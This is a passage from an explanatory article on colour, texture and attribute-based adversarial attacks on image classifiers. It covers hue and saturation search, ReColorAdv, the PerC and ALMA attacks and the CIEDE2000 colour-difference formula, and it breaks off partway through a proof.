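# Colour, texture and attribute changes as adversarial attacks on image classifiers

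## What a colour, texture or attribute attack is

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns the name of what is in it. Changing an object's colours, its surface texture or an attribute such as hair colour can make the classifier return a wrong name even though people still recognize the object. For example, in *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) took a photograph of a green lizard from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and used a classifier that labelled it correctly. They then ran a short program that shifted every hue by the same distance around the colour wheel and made the whole picture more or less colourful, trying different amounts until the label changed. Five more elaborate attacks also made the classifier mislabel the same photograph, one of which added a heavy, unrealistic red.

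The short program comes from Hosseini and Poovendran's *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018). Most earlier research on adversarial examples (inputs that someone alters on purpose so that a model gets them wrong, although a person would still give them the original label) had looked for small changes. Write $x$ for the image, $F$ for the classifier and $\delta$ for what the attacker adds to the pixel values. The standard problem is then

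$$\min \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(x+\delta)\neq F(x),$$

the smallest change that alters the prediction. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) sets beside it another common form, in which the attacker fixes a budget $\epsilon$ in advance and looks within it for the image on which the model's loss, a numerical measure of its error, is greatest. Either way, smallness is what keeps the label right: a change that people can hardly see should not turn a dog into a cat.

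Hosseini and Poovendran dropped the size and wrote the condition on the label into the problem itself:

$$\text{find } x^* \text{ such that } \Omega(x^*)=\Omega(x) \text{ and } F(x^*)\neq F(x).$$

Here $\Omega$ stands for human vision, which in practice means the label a person would give. An attack that changes a meaningful property of the image, with no limit on how much the pixel values change, is called a semantic attack. Later papers more often use "unrestricted", a broader term that also covers images generated from scratch.

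The definition has two problems. First, it compares the new label with the model's earlier label rather than the true one, so an edit that corrects a mistake would count as a success. Fazlija and colleagues avoid this by using only originals that have exactly one right label and that the model classifies correctly. Second, no program computes $\Omega$. Hosseini and Poovendran instead rely on an assumption from research on how people learn words, that people name objects by shape more than by colour or texture. A picture whose colours change but whose shapes stay intact should therefore keep its label.

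### Why a limit on pixel change does not fit

The size of $\delta$ is usually an $L_p$ norm. For two images with $d$ channel values each,

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_p=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d}|x_i-\hat{x}_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

$L_2$ is straight-line distance, $L_0$ counts the values that differ, and $L_\infty$ is the largest single difference. An $L_p$ bound caps one of these distances. For instance, under an $L_\infty$ bound of 8/255, no channel value can change by more than 8 of its 255 steps.

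Turning the hue of a pure red pixel, (255, 0, 0), a third of the way round the colour wheel makes it pure green, (0, 255, 0), and changes two of its channels by about 32 times the permitted amount. Most pixels in photographs are duller and change less, but a plainly visible recolouring still breaks the bound. Raising the bound does not help, because a bound of 255 steps allows not only the green version but every other image of the same size, including random noise and pictures of trucks.

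Colour changes can differ from the usual additive attacks in structure as well as size. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) contrasts an additive change, $(x_1+\delta_1,\dots,x_n+\delta_n)$, with a change that applies one function to every pixel, $(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n))$. Additive changes treat each pixel separately, and large ones soon obscure the picture with noise. A single function gives pixels of the same colour the same new colour. If the function is also smooth, outlines and shading largely survive, and people tolerate a much bigger shift.

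$L_p$ distance is also an unreliable measure of similarity in general. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two small pictures of animals that a slight rotation or shift had turned into adversarial examples. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 channel values differed from the original, and the largest difference was at least 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the animals look much the same to a person. They also altered about 4% of the pixels in pictures of handwritten digits, an amount comparable to earlier attacks, and people then named the digits correctly only 3% of the time. This shows that a small distance does not guarantee that the label stays the same. It does not show that people can see ordinary small-change attacks, because these pictures were designed to mislead people. *Is current research on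 adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) adds that no single norm accounts for every aspect of human similarity judgements.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the Lp bound is a poor match for real threats, but defend it as precise enough to test against. In their view, a model that fails within the bound will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too, but passing shows nothing about those attacks. Passing an Lp test therefore doesn't tell a tester whether a model can withstand colour changes.

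### Describing colour

Screens and most classifiers represent a colour as amounts of red, green and blue (RGB). Equal distances in RGB do not look equal to people. No channel carries brightness alone, so it is awkward to change a colour in RGB without also changing light and shade.

HSV represents the same information as RGB using hue, saturation and value. Hue is the position on the colour wheel, running from 0 to 1 with red at both ends. Saturation is colourfulness, with 0 for grey, and value is the largest of the three RGB channels. A hue shift leaves value unchanged and has no effect on grey pixels. Hosseini and Poovendran treat value as containing the object's structure, but this is only roughly true, because pure yellow looks far lighter than pure blue even though both have the same value. A hue shift can therefore weaken or even reverse the contrast between two parts of an object.

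CIELAB and CIELUV keep one coordinate for lightness and two for colour, and distance in both spaces roughly matches the difference people perceive. When Laidlaw and Feizi attacked one photograph in both RGB and CIELUV, the RGB version had bright green artefacts and the CIELUV version looked more realistic. They also tried HSV, but found the conversion from RGB hard to differentiate, which makes it harder for an attacker to calculate which way to move a colour. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) lists other attacks that use HSV, CIELAB or YUV, another space that separates brightness from colour. It also lists some that replace the $L_2$ distance with CIEDE2000, a formula for the perceived difference between two colours.

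### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals and can compute gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the image raises the model's error fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes attacks in which the attacker receives confidence scores from those in which the attacker receives only the final label. It uses "gray-box" for attacks with partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its parameters. The hue and saturation search needs only the label. An attacker who cannot query the target can alter an image using a substitute model and then try it on the target. If the image also fools the target, the attack is said to transfer.

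What the attacker knows and which changes they may make together form the threat model. Carlini and colleagues say it should be stated exactly, because a claim of robustness without one is hard to refute. They also advise testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Resistance to white-box attacks implies resistance to black-box attacks, but not the reverse.

An attacker may accept any wrong label or aim for a chosen one, which is harder. In 2018 Hosseini and Poovendran used colour shifts to attack VGG16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. When they aimed for a chosen label, the attack succeeded 35.4% of the time on images that the network had originally classified correctly. On average, colour shifts could therefore change an image's label to about three of the nine wrong ones.

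When the goal was any wrong label, they reported accuracy under attack, which is the share of test images still classified correctly after the attack has searched for an error. It was 5.7%, against 93.6% on the untouched images. Other papers report the attack success rate, the share of attacked images on which the attack reaches its goal. Counting only the images that VGG16 originally classified correctly, the same result is a success rate of about 94% (87.9 points lost out of 93.6). Papers do not always use the same denominator, so their success rates may not be directly comparable.

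The model also matters. Seven years later, Fazlija and colleagues applied the same kind of colour shift to 2,966 ImageNet photographs, again aiming for any wrong label, and succeeded on 14.2%. They chose photographs that their classifier, a ResNet-50, labelled correctly and with high confidence. The classifier had undergone adversarial training, which searches for new altered images as the model learns and trains it on them with their correct labels. Here the training covered pixel changes within L-infinity 4/255. A model trained this way is called an Lp-robust model, and this one still misclassified the lizard.

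### Recognizable, natural-looking, unnoticed

Papers on these attacks often call their images "imperceptible" or "natural" without distinguishing between at least three properties: whether a person can still recognize the object, whether the picture looks like an ordinary, unaltered one, and whether a person can see any difference when comparing it side by side with the original.

The red lizard is still a lizard, but hardly anyone would take the picture for an untouched photograph, and the change is glaring beside the original. Human raters gave images from the attack that produced it, Natural Color Fool, an average score of −1.69 on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), compared with +1.03 for real photographs. But the attack had the highest success rate of the six, at 92.2%.

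If a car is repainted from red to blue, anyone who sees both pictures will notice the change, but someone who sees only the blue car has no reason to be suspicious. An altered image can also look natural and no longer match its original label, because an image generator can produce an ordinary picture of something else.

The constraints on an altered image depend on the attacker's goal. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) describe someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get it past an automatic copyright filter. The streamer can crop the picture or film a television screen. Viewers can tell the video has been altered but don't mind, because they want to watch the fight. Gilmer and colleagues call this constraint content-preserving. An attacker who wears a mask to fool a face-recognition system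 faces a different constraint, which they call non-suspicious. The attacker has to avoid looking suspicious, but there may be no original for anyone to compare. They reserve "indistinguishable" for a change that nobody can detect by comparing the result with the original. They found little security reason to require indistinguishable changes, although most defence papers of the time took that requirement for granted.

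Papers differ on what requirement an adversarial change must meet. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) calls it a common misunderstanding that adversarial examples are imperceptible by definition. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) studies only altered images that people cannot tell from the original, and treats them as a subset of unrestricted adversarial examples. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) allows large, visible changes as long as they do not disturb normal human observation. This condition could mean that people must still recognise what the image shows, or that the image must still look natural.

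Fazlija and colleagues do require "imperceptibility", which they define as a difference of no more than a set tolerance (0.2 points in their study) between the average ratings of altered and real images. But their raters judged images one at a time, without seeing the original, so the standard is closer to looking natural than to an unnoticed change. The blue car could pass this test but would fail the one in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. They also compare altered images with the ones the attacker started from rather than with good photography, which is sensible because many ImageNet pictures are old, badly lit and low in resolution.

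### What a tester has to decide

An attacker first chooses which property to change, because that determines whether the original label can still be correct. Changing colour preserves the label only where people do not use colour to tell the classes apart. Even then, the classifier may rely on it heavily. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), a green tint over the whole picture was associated with the wrong label "golf cart", apparently because ordinary photographs of golf carts contain a lot of grass.

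It is harder to limit how far a property such as hue may change than to set a pixel budget. Hue can rotate all the way around the colour wheel, while saturation ranges from grey to garish colour. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate against the size of the permitted change until the attack always succeeds. For unbounded attacks, they recommend reporting the size of the changes instead. A colour test can follow this advice if it measures change as a range of hue or a perceived colour difference.

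An attack's success also depends on how it searches for a change that fools the model. Random trials are unlikely to find rare failures: if a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the fault. The number of tries matters even when failures are common. A single random hue shift fooled VGG16 on a little over 14% of images, and up to 1,000 tries per image brought its accuracy down to 5.7%. Depending on the number of tries, a tester could correctly report that the network withstands colour shifts on about 86% of images or on about 6%. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper limit on how well the model would do against the best possible attacker. If the tester runs several attacks, an image should count as a failure when any one of them succeeds.

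Last, someone has to stand in for $\Omega$. Hosseini and Poovendran judged for themselves that the objects in their pictures were recognizable. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a stricter test for a public contest in which attackers could submit any image of a bird or a bicycle. An attack would win only if every human judge agreed on what the picture showed and the model confidently gave the other label. Requiring unanimity keeps ambiguous pictures from counting as the model's mistakes, but it leaves borderline cases untested. Birds and bicycles are also easy to tell apart, whereas ImageNet's label for the lizard is "green lizard", and a judge with a thousand labels to choose from might not pick that one for an animal that is now red.

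## Limiting colour changes by perceived difference

To cap a colour change, a tester needs a number for how different two colours look. The simplest is the straight-line distance between them in CIELAB. Converting an RGB colour means first undoing the brightness curve that image files use, then applying a linear formula that gives three quantities, X, Y and Z, of which Y measures luminance. The CIELAB coordinates are

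$$L^*=116f\!\left(\tfrac{Y}{Y_n}\right)-16,\quad a^*=500\left[f\!\left(\tfrac{X}{X_n}\right)-f\!\left(\tfrac{Y}{Y_n}\right)\right],\quad b^*=200\left[f\!\left(\tfrac{Y}{Y_n}\right)-f\!\left(\tfrac{Z}{Z_n}\right)\right].$$

$X_n$, $Y_n$ and $Z_n$ describe the reference white, and $f$ is a cube root, except for very dark colours, where a straight line replaces it. $L^*$ runs from black at 0 to white at 100, $a^*$ roughly from green to red, and $b^*$ from blue to yellow. The distance is then

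$$\Delta E_{ab}=\sqrt{(\Delta L^*)^2+(\Delta a^*)^2+(\Delta b^*)^2}.$$

Bassett, Graves and Reilly (2020), in *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations*, drew crosses on a pure blue background, (0, 0, 255), each differing from the blue by 51 steps in a single channel. Adding 51 steps to red gives a CIELAB distance of 3.04, while adding the same amount to green gives 17.23. Green contributes over three times as much to luminance as red does, and adding it here also makes the blue much less vivid.

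*Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2019) makes a similar comparison by adding random noise of up to 15 steps to a vivid green patch. The noise was visible in the green channel, but identical noise in the blue channel was not.

### CIEDE2000 term by term

CIELAB distance is only roughly right. Among vivid colours especially, it overstates the difference people see. The International Commission on Illumination's later formula, CIEDE2000, starts from the same coordinates and corrects them:

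$$\Delta E_{00}=\sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta L'}{k_LS_L}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\Delta C'}{k_CS_C}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\Delta H'}{k_HS_H}\right)^2+R_T\,\frac{\Delta C'}{k_CS_C}\,\frac{\Delta H'}{k_HS_H}}.$$

$\Delta L'$ is the difference in lightness. $\Delta C'$ is the difference in chroma, a colour's distance from grey. $\Delta H'$ is the difference in hue, converted from an angle into a distance by $\Delta H'=2\sqrt{C'_1C'_2}\,\sin(\Delta h'/2)$, so the same difference in hue angle gives a larger $\Delta H'$ between two vivid colours than between two dull ones. The primes mark a small adjustment that scales up $a^*$ for greyish colours. The three $k$ factors allow for viewing conditions and are normally 1.

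The weights depend on the averages of the two colours, which a bar marks:

$$S_L=1+\frac{0.015(\bar L'-50)^2}{\sqrt{20+(\bar L'-50)^2}},\qquad S_C=1+0.045\,\bar C',\qquad S_H=1+0.015\,\bar C'\,T,$$

$$T=1-0.17\cos(\bar h'-30^\circ)+0.24\cos 2\bar h'+0.32\cos(3\bar h'+6^\circ)-0.20\cos(4\bar h'-63^\circ).$$

A larger weight makes a difference count for less. Lightness differences count most at medium lightness. Chroma and hue differences count for less as colours become more vivid, and the reduction for hue differences also depends on the hue.

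The last term deals with blues. The colours that look equally far from a given blue form an ellipse in CIELAB, and in that region the ellipse is tilted, so chroma and hue cannot be treated separately. Its coefficient is

$$R_T=-2\sqrt{\frac{\bar C'^7}{\bar C'^7+25^7}}\;\sin\!\left(60^\circ e^{-\left((\bar h'-275^\circ)/25^\circ\right)^2}\right),$$

which is close to zero for any hue far from 275°.

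The pure blue background has CIELAB coordinates of about (32.3, 79.2, −107.9), and the cross with extra green, (0, 51, 255), has coordinates of about (37.1, 64.7, −99.9).

| | Difference | Weight | Difference ÷ weight | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness | 4.79 | 1.22 | 3.93 | 15.41 |
| Chroma | −14.82 | 6.69 | −2.22 | 4.91 |
| Hue | −7.38 | 2.04 | −3.61 | 13.04 |

Here $R_T$ is −0.51, so the last term is −0.51 × (−2.22) × (−3.61), about −4.08. The four terms add up to 29.28, and the square root is 5.41. Chroma changed the most but contributes the least after weighting. The same calculation gives 1.56 for the cross with extra red, so the ratio between the two crosses has fallen from 5.7 to 3.5.

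### Reading the scale

*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual interpretation of CIEDE2000 values. People can't see a difference below 1, but they can see one between 1 and 2 if they look closely, and between 2 and 10 at a glance. Above 10, the colours count as different. By this scale, people have to look closely to see the red cross but not the green one.

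The thresholds may not hold for photographs, which have texture, because the formula's developers fitted it to people's judgements of uniform patches of similar colours. The formula compares each pixel with its counterpart in the original and ignores the neighbouring pixels, but a speckle that stands out in a clear sky can disappear in grass. In 2024, He et al. treated colour difference between photographs as a separate problem and proposed a measure that compares the distribution of colours at several scales. The conversion to CIELAB is also partly guesswork, because image collections don't usually record how the pictures were taken. Rony and colleagues had to assume a standard RGB space and a daylight white.

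The scale also describes only whether people notice a change. A cap of 1 or 2 therefore excludes most of the recolourings that a semantic attack would use, such as repainting a red car blue. A cap high enough to allow them falls in the range where the least data supports the formula.

### The PerC attacks

Zhao and colleagues put CIEDE2000 inside the search for an adversarial example. They started from an attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2017, which minimizes the squared $L_2$ size of the change plus a penalty for not yet having fooled the model. Their version, PerC-C&W, replaces the first part:

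$$\min\ \|\Delta E_{00}(x,x')\|_2+\lambda f(x'),\qquad f(x')=\max\!\big(Z(x')_y-\max_{i\neq y}Z(x')_i,\,-\kappa\big).$$

$Z$ is the model's raw class scores and $y$ is the correct label, so $f$ falls as the correct label's score drops relative to the others. $\kappa$ sets how far that score must end up below the highest other score. The colour term, which Zhao and colleagues call $C_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared CIEDE2000 differences over all pixels.

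The drawback is that the best value of $\lambda$, which balances the two parts, varies greatly from image to image, so the attack has to repeat the whole search with different values. PerC-AL avoids this by optimising for one goal at a time. At each step it checks whether the current image fools the model. If not, it changes the pixels in the direction that raises the classification loss (or, when the attacker wants a chosen label, lowers the loss for that label). If the image fools the model, it changes the pixels to reduce $C_2$. It then rounds the values to ones that an ordinary image file can store. The search repeatedly crosses the boundary between right and wrong labels in shrinking steps, and the attack returns the successful image with the smallest $C_2$.

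The test used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs of 299 × 299 pixels and Inception v3, a convolutional network, with full access to the model. Every attack reached its chosen wrong label on every image. These are the average sizes of the changes at the largest search budgets:

| Attack | $L_2$ | Largest channel change, in steps of 255 | $C_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM (repeated small steps, limits the largest change) | 2.51 | 1.59 | 317.96 |
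| Carlini and Wagner | 0.92 | 8.45 | 114.36 |
| DDN (a faster $L_2$ attack) | 0.82 | 7.62 | 111.65 |
| PerC-C&W | 1.22 | 15.57 | 67.79 |
| PerC-AL | 1.13 | 17.04 | 57.10 |

I-FGSM has by far the smallest maximum change but by far the greatest total colour difference, because it alters nearly the whole image slightly. PerC-AL has the reverse pattern. The ranking of these attacks by size therefore depends almost entirely on which measure the tester uses.

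It is less clear how much of this a viewer would see. If $C_2$ were spread evenly over the picture, the Carlini and Wagner images would differ from their originals by 0.38 per pixel and the PerC-AL images by 0.19, both well below 1. Zhao and colleagues accept that the advantage may be slight for changes this small. They emphasize attacks that must succeed by a wide margin. With $\kappa=40$ and any wrong label allowed, the average $C_2$ was 241.92 for Carlini and Wagner and 115.17 for PerC-AL. They supported the claim about visibility with example pictures and $C_2$, the quantity their attacks minimize, and didn't ask human raters.

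They also report that the larger RGB changes transfer better, though the transfer rates are low. On 767 images that all the models had classified correctly, PerC-AL with $\kappa=40$ fooled VGG-16 7.2% of the time and ResNet-152 2.4%, compared with 5.1% and 1.7% for Carlini and Wagner.

### When a total hides a patch

A total can't confirm the assumption that the differences are spread evenly over the image. If an attack put the whole of PerC-AL's 57.10 into a square of 10 × 10 pixels, $C_2$ would be exactly the same, but each of those pixels would differ from the original by 5.7, which people should see at a glance on a smooth surface. A plain average over the image would be even more misleading, because it would give the patch a score of 0.006, about a thirtieth of the score for the even spread that nobody could see. A tester who reports a total should also report the greatest difference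 found in any small window.

Bassett and colleagues limit each pixel separately. Their Color-Aware attack works in CIELAB and moves every pixel by a distance $\alpha$:

$$x'_{\text{LAB}}=x_{\text{LAB}}+\alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},$$

where $g$ is the direction at that pixel which helps the attack most. No patch can then take more than its share in a single step. In their experiments, though, they ran 5 or 10 steps, each starting from the last image, and the total can exceed $\alpha$ unless the attacker caps that too.

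They chose CIELAB over CIEDE2000 for speed. CIEDE2000 isn't a straight-line distance in any colour space, so the best step can't be found with a one-line formula as it can in CIELAB. Ten steps in CIELAB took 1.81 seconds on an ordinary processor, against 1.71 for the same kind of attack in RGB. But CIELAB is less accurate for vivid colours. It gives the green cross a difference of 17.23, while CIEDE2000 gives 5.41, so a cap on CIELAB distance rules out some changes that people would hardly mind.

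A uniform cap still allows speckle in a clear sky. The edge-aware version multiplies $\alpha$ by a weight between 0 and 1 from an edge detector, which leaves smooth areas almost unchanged. Bassett and colleagues tested it on 100 photographs that Inception v3 had classified correctly. It succeeded on 91% of them, both when any wrong label counted and when the target was "coffee mug". The version without edge weights succeeded on all of them. On a picture of a tank, the edge-aware version made a larger $L_2$ change than the other attacks, but the researchers found its change the hardest to see. For the wider comparison, they used an automatic quality score instead of human judges.

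Zhao and colleagues tried something similar by multiplying the colour difference at each pixel by $1-\sigma$, where $\sigma$ measures how much the surrounding 3 × 3 square varies. This shifts the attack's changes from smooth regions to busy ones.

### A stronger search and a faulty formula

Rony and colleagues kept CIEDE2000 and improved the search. Their attack, ALMA, minimizes a distance $D$ on condition that the model gets the label wrong. It measures progress towards that condition by

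$$h=\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

the right label's lead over its closest rival, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Dividing by the gap means that a model can't upset the attack merely by producing very large or very small scores. ALMA then follows the gradient of $D$ plus a penalty on $h$. This is an augmented Lagrangian method, which means that it adjusts the weight of the penalty as it goes and doesn't have to guess it in advance. The weight rises while the label is still right and falls once it is wrong. A running average smooths the adjustments, because without one the weight jumps about and the final change comes out larger. Any distance with a usable gradient can serve as $D$.

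Each attack had 1,000 steps to produce any wrong label for each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. ALMA always fooled an ordinary ResNet-50, with a median colour difference of 0.13. PerC-AL also always succeeded, but its median was 1.07. For two adversarially trained versions of the network, the medians were 1.34 and 1.46 with ALMA, and 6.07 and 6.12 with PerC-AL. These medians are on a different scale from Zhao and colleagues' totals and are meaningful only relative to one another. A tester who relied on PerC-AL would have overestimated the adversarially trained models' margin by a factor of more than four.

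Part of the gap may come from a programming error. Rony and colleagues tested the public PerC code on a published set of colour pairs with known differences and found that its implementation of CIEDE2000 gave wrong values and gradients. The error may also affect the $C_2$ figures that Zhao and colleagues reported. Anyone who uses the formula can run the same check in a few minutes.

### Other ways to keep a change out of sight

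In *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022) split an image into a coarse version and fine detail, and penalize changes to the coarse version instead of using colour distance. This pushes the attack into edges and texture. On ImageNet their images scored 3.90 on FID, an automatic measure of how far one set of images differs from another (lower is closer), while PerC-AL's scored 11.56. On the tiny CIFAR-10 pictures, PerC-AL's largest channel change was about 46 steps of 255, three times that of Carlini and Wagner, and its FID was slightly worse too. These results show that a low CIEDE2000 total doesn't guarantee a good score on other measures, but they don't prove that people would prefer the frequency limit, because FID doesn't model colour vision.

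*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* tested directly whether people notice its attack. The attack shifts an image's colour information by small distances and leaves luminance unchanged, on the principle that people notice errors in brightness more readily than errors in colour. The researchers showed 77 people pairs of pictures side by side with no time limit. Participants called the altered picture the same as the original 77.53% of the time, compared with 87.01% for identical pairs and 50.51% for an attack that shifts brightness along with colour. The study used only ten photographs, and it reports 1,860 answers, although 77 people judging 30 pairs each would have given 2,310. The attack also needs images with some colour, so the researchers left out 97 of 1,000 photographs that were too close to grey when they measured its success rate. Zhao and colleagues likewise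 found that neither their attacks nor the RGB ones could hide a change well in smooth, greyish regions.

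## Changing all the colours in an image by one rule

The attacks in the previous section choose a new colour for each pixel separately. A colour mapping instead applies one function to every pixel's colour. Some mappings have two adjustable numbers and others nearly fifty thousand, and an attacker has to search the small and large ones differently.

### Two numbers and a thousand tries

Hosseini and Poovendran's search adjusts a hue shift $\delta_H$ and a saturation shift $\delta_S$. Every pixel gets the same two shifts, because separate random shifts would cover the picture in visible noise:

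$$x^*_H=(x_H+\delta_H)\bmod 1,\qquad x^*_S=\mathrm{clip}(x_S+\delta_S,\,0,\,1),\qquad x^*_V=x_V.$$

The "mod 1" wraps any hue past the end of the colour wheel around to the start. The clip sets saturations below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1.

On try $i$, counting from 0, the program draws $\delta_H$ uniformly from the whole wheel and $\delta_S$ uniformly from the range $-i/N$ to $i/N$, where $N$ is the maximum number of tries, here 1,000. The first try therefore changes only the hue. By try 100 the saturation can shift by up to 0.1, and by the end by almost the full range. The program returns the first picture that changes the label, or nothing if all the tries fail. Hosseini and Poovendran widen the range slowly because large saturation shifts make pictures grey or garish. They want the smallest saturation shift that works, but the search only approximates it because it stops at the first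 success.

A brick-red pixel with RGB values (200, 60, 40) has a saturation of 0.8 and a hue of 0.02, just past red. Shifting the hue by a third of the wheel gives (40, 200, 60), a bright green. The red channel drops by 160 steps, 20 times the usual L-infinity limit of 8.

The value is 200 before and after the shift, but the CIELAB lightness rises from about 47 to about 71. A shift of two thirds gives (60, 40, 200), a blue with a lightness of only 31. Suppose the red object stands in front of a mid-grey wall, (130, 130, 130), with a lightness of 54, which a hue shift does not change. The object is darker than the wall before the first shift and lighter after it, so the contrast along its outline reverses, even in a greyscale copy. If a classifier then fails, the change in lightness may be responsible as well as the change in hue.

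Adding to the saturation can also tint every grey or white area, such as a road or a white wall. These areas have no hue, but conversion programs usually record their hue as 0, so they take on whatever hue the program has picked.

Some images are much harder to attack this way than others. In the CIFAR-10 test, VGG16 misclassified just over 14% of the images on the first try. If every image had the same 14% chance of being misclassified on each try, fewer than one in a thousand would survive 50 tries, but 5.7% survived 1,000. Because there are only two numbers to search, a tester can also replace the random draws with a fixed grid of, say, 50 hue shifts by 20 saturation shifts, which uses the same 1,000 queries and gives the same answer every time.

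The main criticism of the method is that its images can look unrealistic. Laidlaw and Feizi point out green skies and purple fields of grass among the published examples. Shamsabadi (2020), in *ColorFool*, adds that even small shifts can produce unnatural colours. Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020), in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, attribute the problem to applying the same shift across the whole image, since a hue that suits a car may not suit the sky behind it. They call the attack "SemanticAdv", which is also the name of a later attack that edits attributes such as facial features, so a result reported under that name could refer to either one.

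### ReColorAdv

Laidlaw and Feizi's attack, ReColorAdv, can shift different colours in different directions. The hue and saturation search is a special case of the same idea, with $f(h,s,v)=(h+\delta_H,\,s+\delta_S,\,v)$. ReColorAdv lays a grid of points $g_1,\dots,g_m$ over the colour space and gives each point an adjustable new colour $\theta_j$. A pixel whose colour falls between grid points lies in a small box with a grid point at each of its eight corners. Its new colour is a weighted average of the new colours at the corners,

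$$f(c)=\sum_{j=1}^{8}w_j\,\theta_j,$$

where nearer corners count for more and the weights add up to 1. This is trilinear interpolation.

Each colour axis has a cap $\epsilon_i$ on how far a grid point may move along it. Since interpolation averages the shifts at the corners, the colours in between stay within the cap too. A penalty then discourages similar colours from moving in different directions:

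$$L_{\text{smooth}}=\sum_{j}\;\sum_{k\in N(j)}\big\|(\theta_j-g_j)-(\theta_k-g_k)\big\|_2,$$

where $N(j)$ contains the neighbours of grid point $j$. The penalty is zero if every colour shifts by the same amount. It is high if one green turns yellow while a slightly darker green turns blue.

The attack uses gradients to minimize the Carlini and Wagner penalty from the previous section, with $\kappa=0$, plus $\lambda L_{\text{smooth}}$, with $\lambda=0.05$. After each step, it pulls any shift that exceeds the cap back to the cap. Laidlaw and Feizi's printed formula for the penalty swaps the score for $y$ and the highest other score, so it works only if $y$ stands for a wrong label that the attacker wants.

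In CIELUV, the grid has 16 levels of lightness and 32 levels on each of the two colour axes. That makes 16,384 points with three numbers each, or 49,152 adjustable numbers, while a CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 channel values. With so many numbers, a single rule restricts the attacker less than it might seem to, because little except the penalty and the cap makes pixels of somewhat different colours change together. Laidlaw and Feizi ran into this problem with a finer lightness grid, which let the attack turn the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple, so they reduced the number of lightness levels.

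The size of the cap in CIELUV is unclear. Laidlaw and Feizi set it to 0.06 on all three axes and say this allows a change of 6 units in lightness, L, and 3 in each colour coordinate, U and V. They wanted a tighter limit on colour because people notice colour changes more. But the cap applies to rescaled coordinates. They divide L by 100, while for U and V they add 100 and then divide by 200. A cap of 0.06 therefore allows a change of 12 units (0.06 × 200) in each of U and V. A colour can then move up to 18 units in all, compared with 7.3 if the limit on U and V is 3. Anyone who repeats the test should check the code, and reports of it should give the cap as 0.06 in rescaled coordinates. The rescaling also leaves out some vivid colours. Pure red has a U of about 175, which becomes 1.375, outside a grid that ends at 1.

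With 300 steps, ReColorAdv in CIELUV brought the accuracy of an undefended ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 down from 92.2% to 3.0%. In RGB, with a cap of about 25 steps of 255 per channel, accuracy fell to 5.9%. Laidlaw and Feizi conclude that CIELUV makes the attack stronger as well as harder to see. In a further comparison with 100 steps, however, they got these accuracies from an undefended model that started at 92.3%:

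| Colour space | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| RGB, a separate function for each channel | 9.3% |
| RGB | 8.2% |
| CIELUV | 4.4% |
| YPbPr, a space for video signals | 2.6% |
| An approximation of HSV that is easier to differentiate | 2.1% |

Attacks in CIELUV are stronger than those in RGB but weaker than those in the two colour spaces that don't follow perceived difference, so the appearance of the altered images is a better reason to use CIELUV than attack strength.

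Dia, Karaletsos and colleagues (2021) got a much weaker result in *Localized Uncertainty Attacks*. They ran ReColorAdv in RGB, with what they describe as the same constraints, on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier that also started at 92.2% accuracy. Its accuracy fell only to 63.76%, nearly 58 points above Laidlaw and Feizi's RGB figure. A model that appears to withstand ReColorAdv may therefore have faced a weak version of it. A quick way to check is to see how much the same code reduced an undefended model's accuracy.

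### Adding small changes to single pixels

Laidlaw and Feizi also combine a global rule with ordinary small changes to individual pixels, and prove that the combination reaches images that neither can reach alone. Two grey pixels are enough to show this. Let their brightnesses be $x_1$ and $x_2$, between 0 and 1. The pixel attack may change each by at most $\epsilon_1$. The global rule multiplies both by the same factor $c$, which lies between $1-\epsilon_2$ and $1+\epsilon_2$, with $\epsilon_2>\epsilon_1>0$. Suppose that the second pixel isn't too dark, so that $x_2>\epsilon_1/\epsilon_2$, and consider the image

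$$\tilde x=\big((1-\epsilon_2)x_1+\epsilon_1,\;\;(1-\epsilon_2)x_2\big).$$

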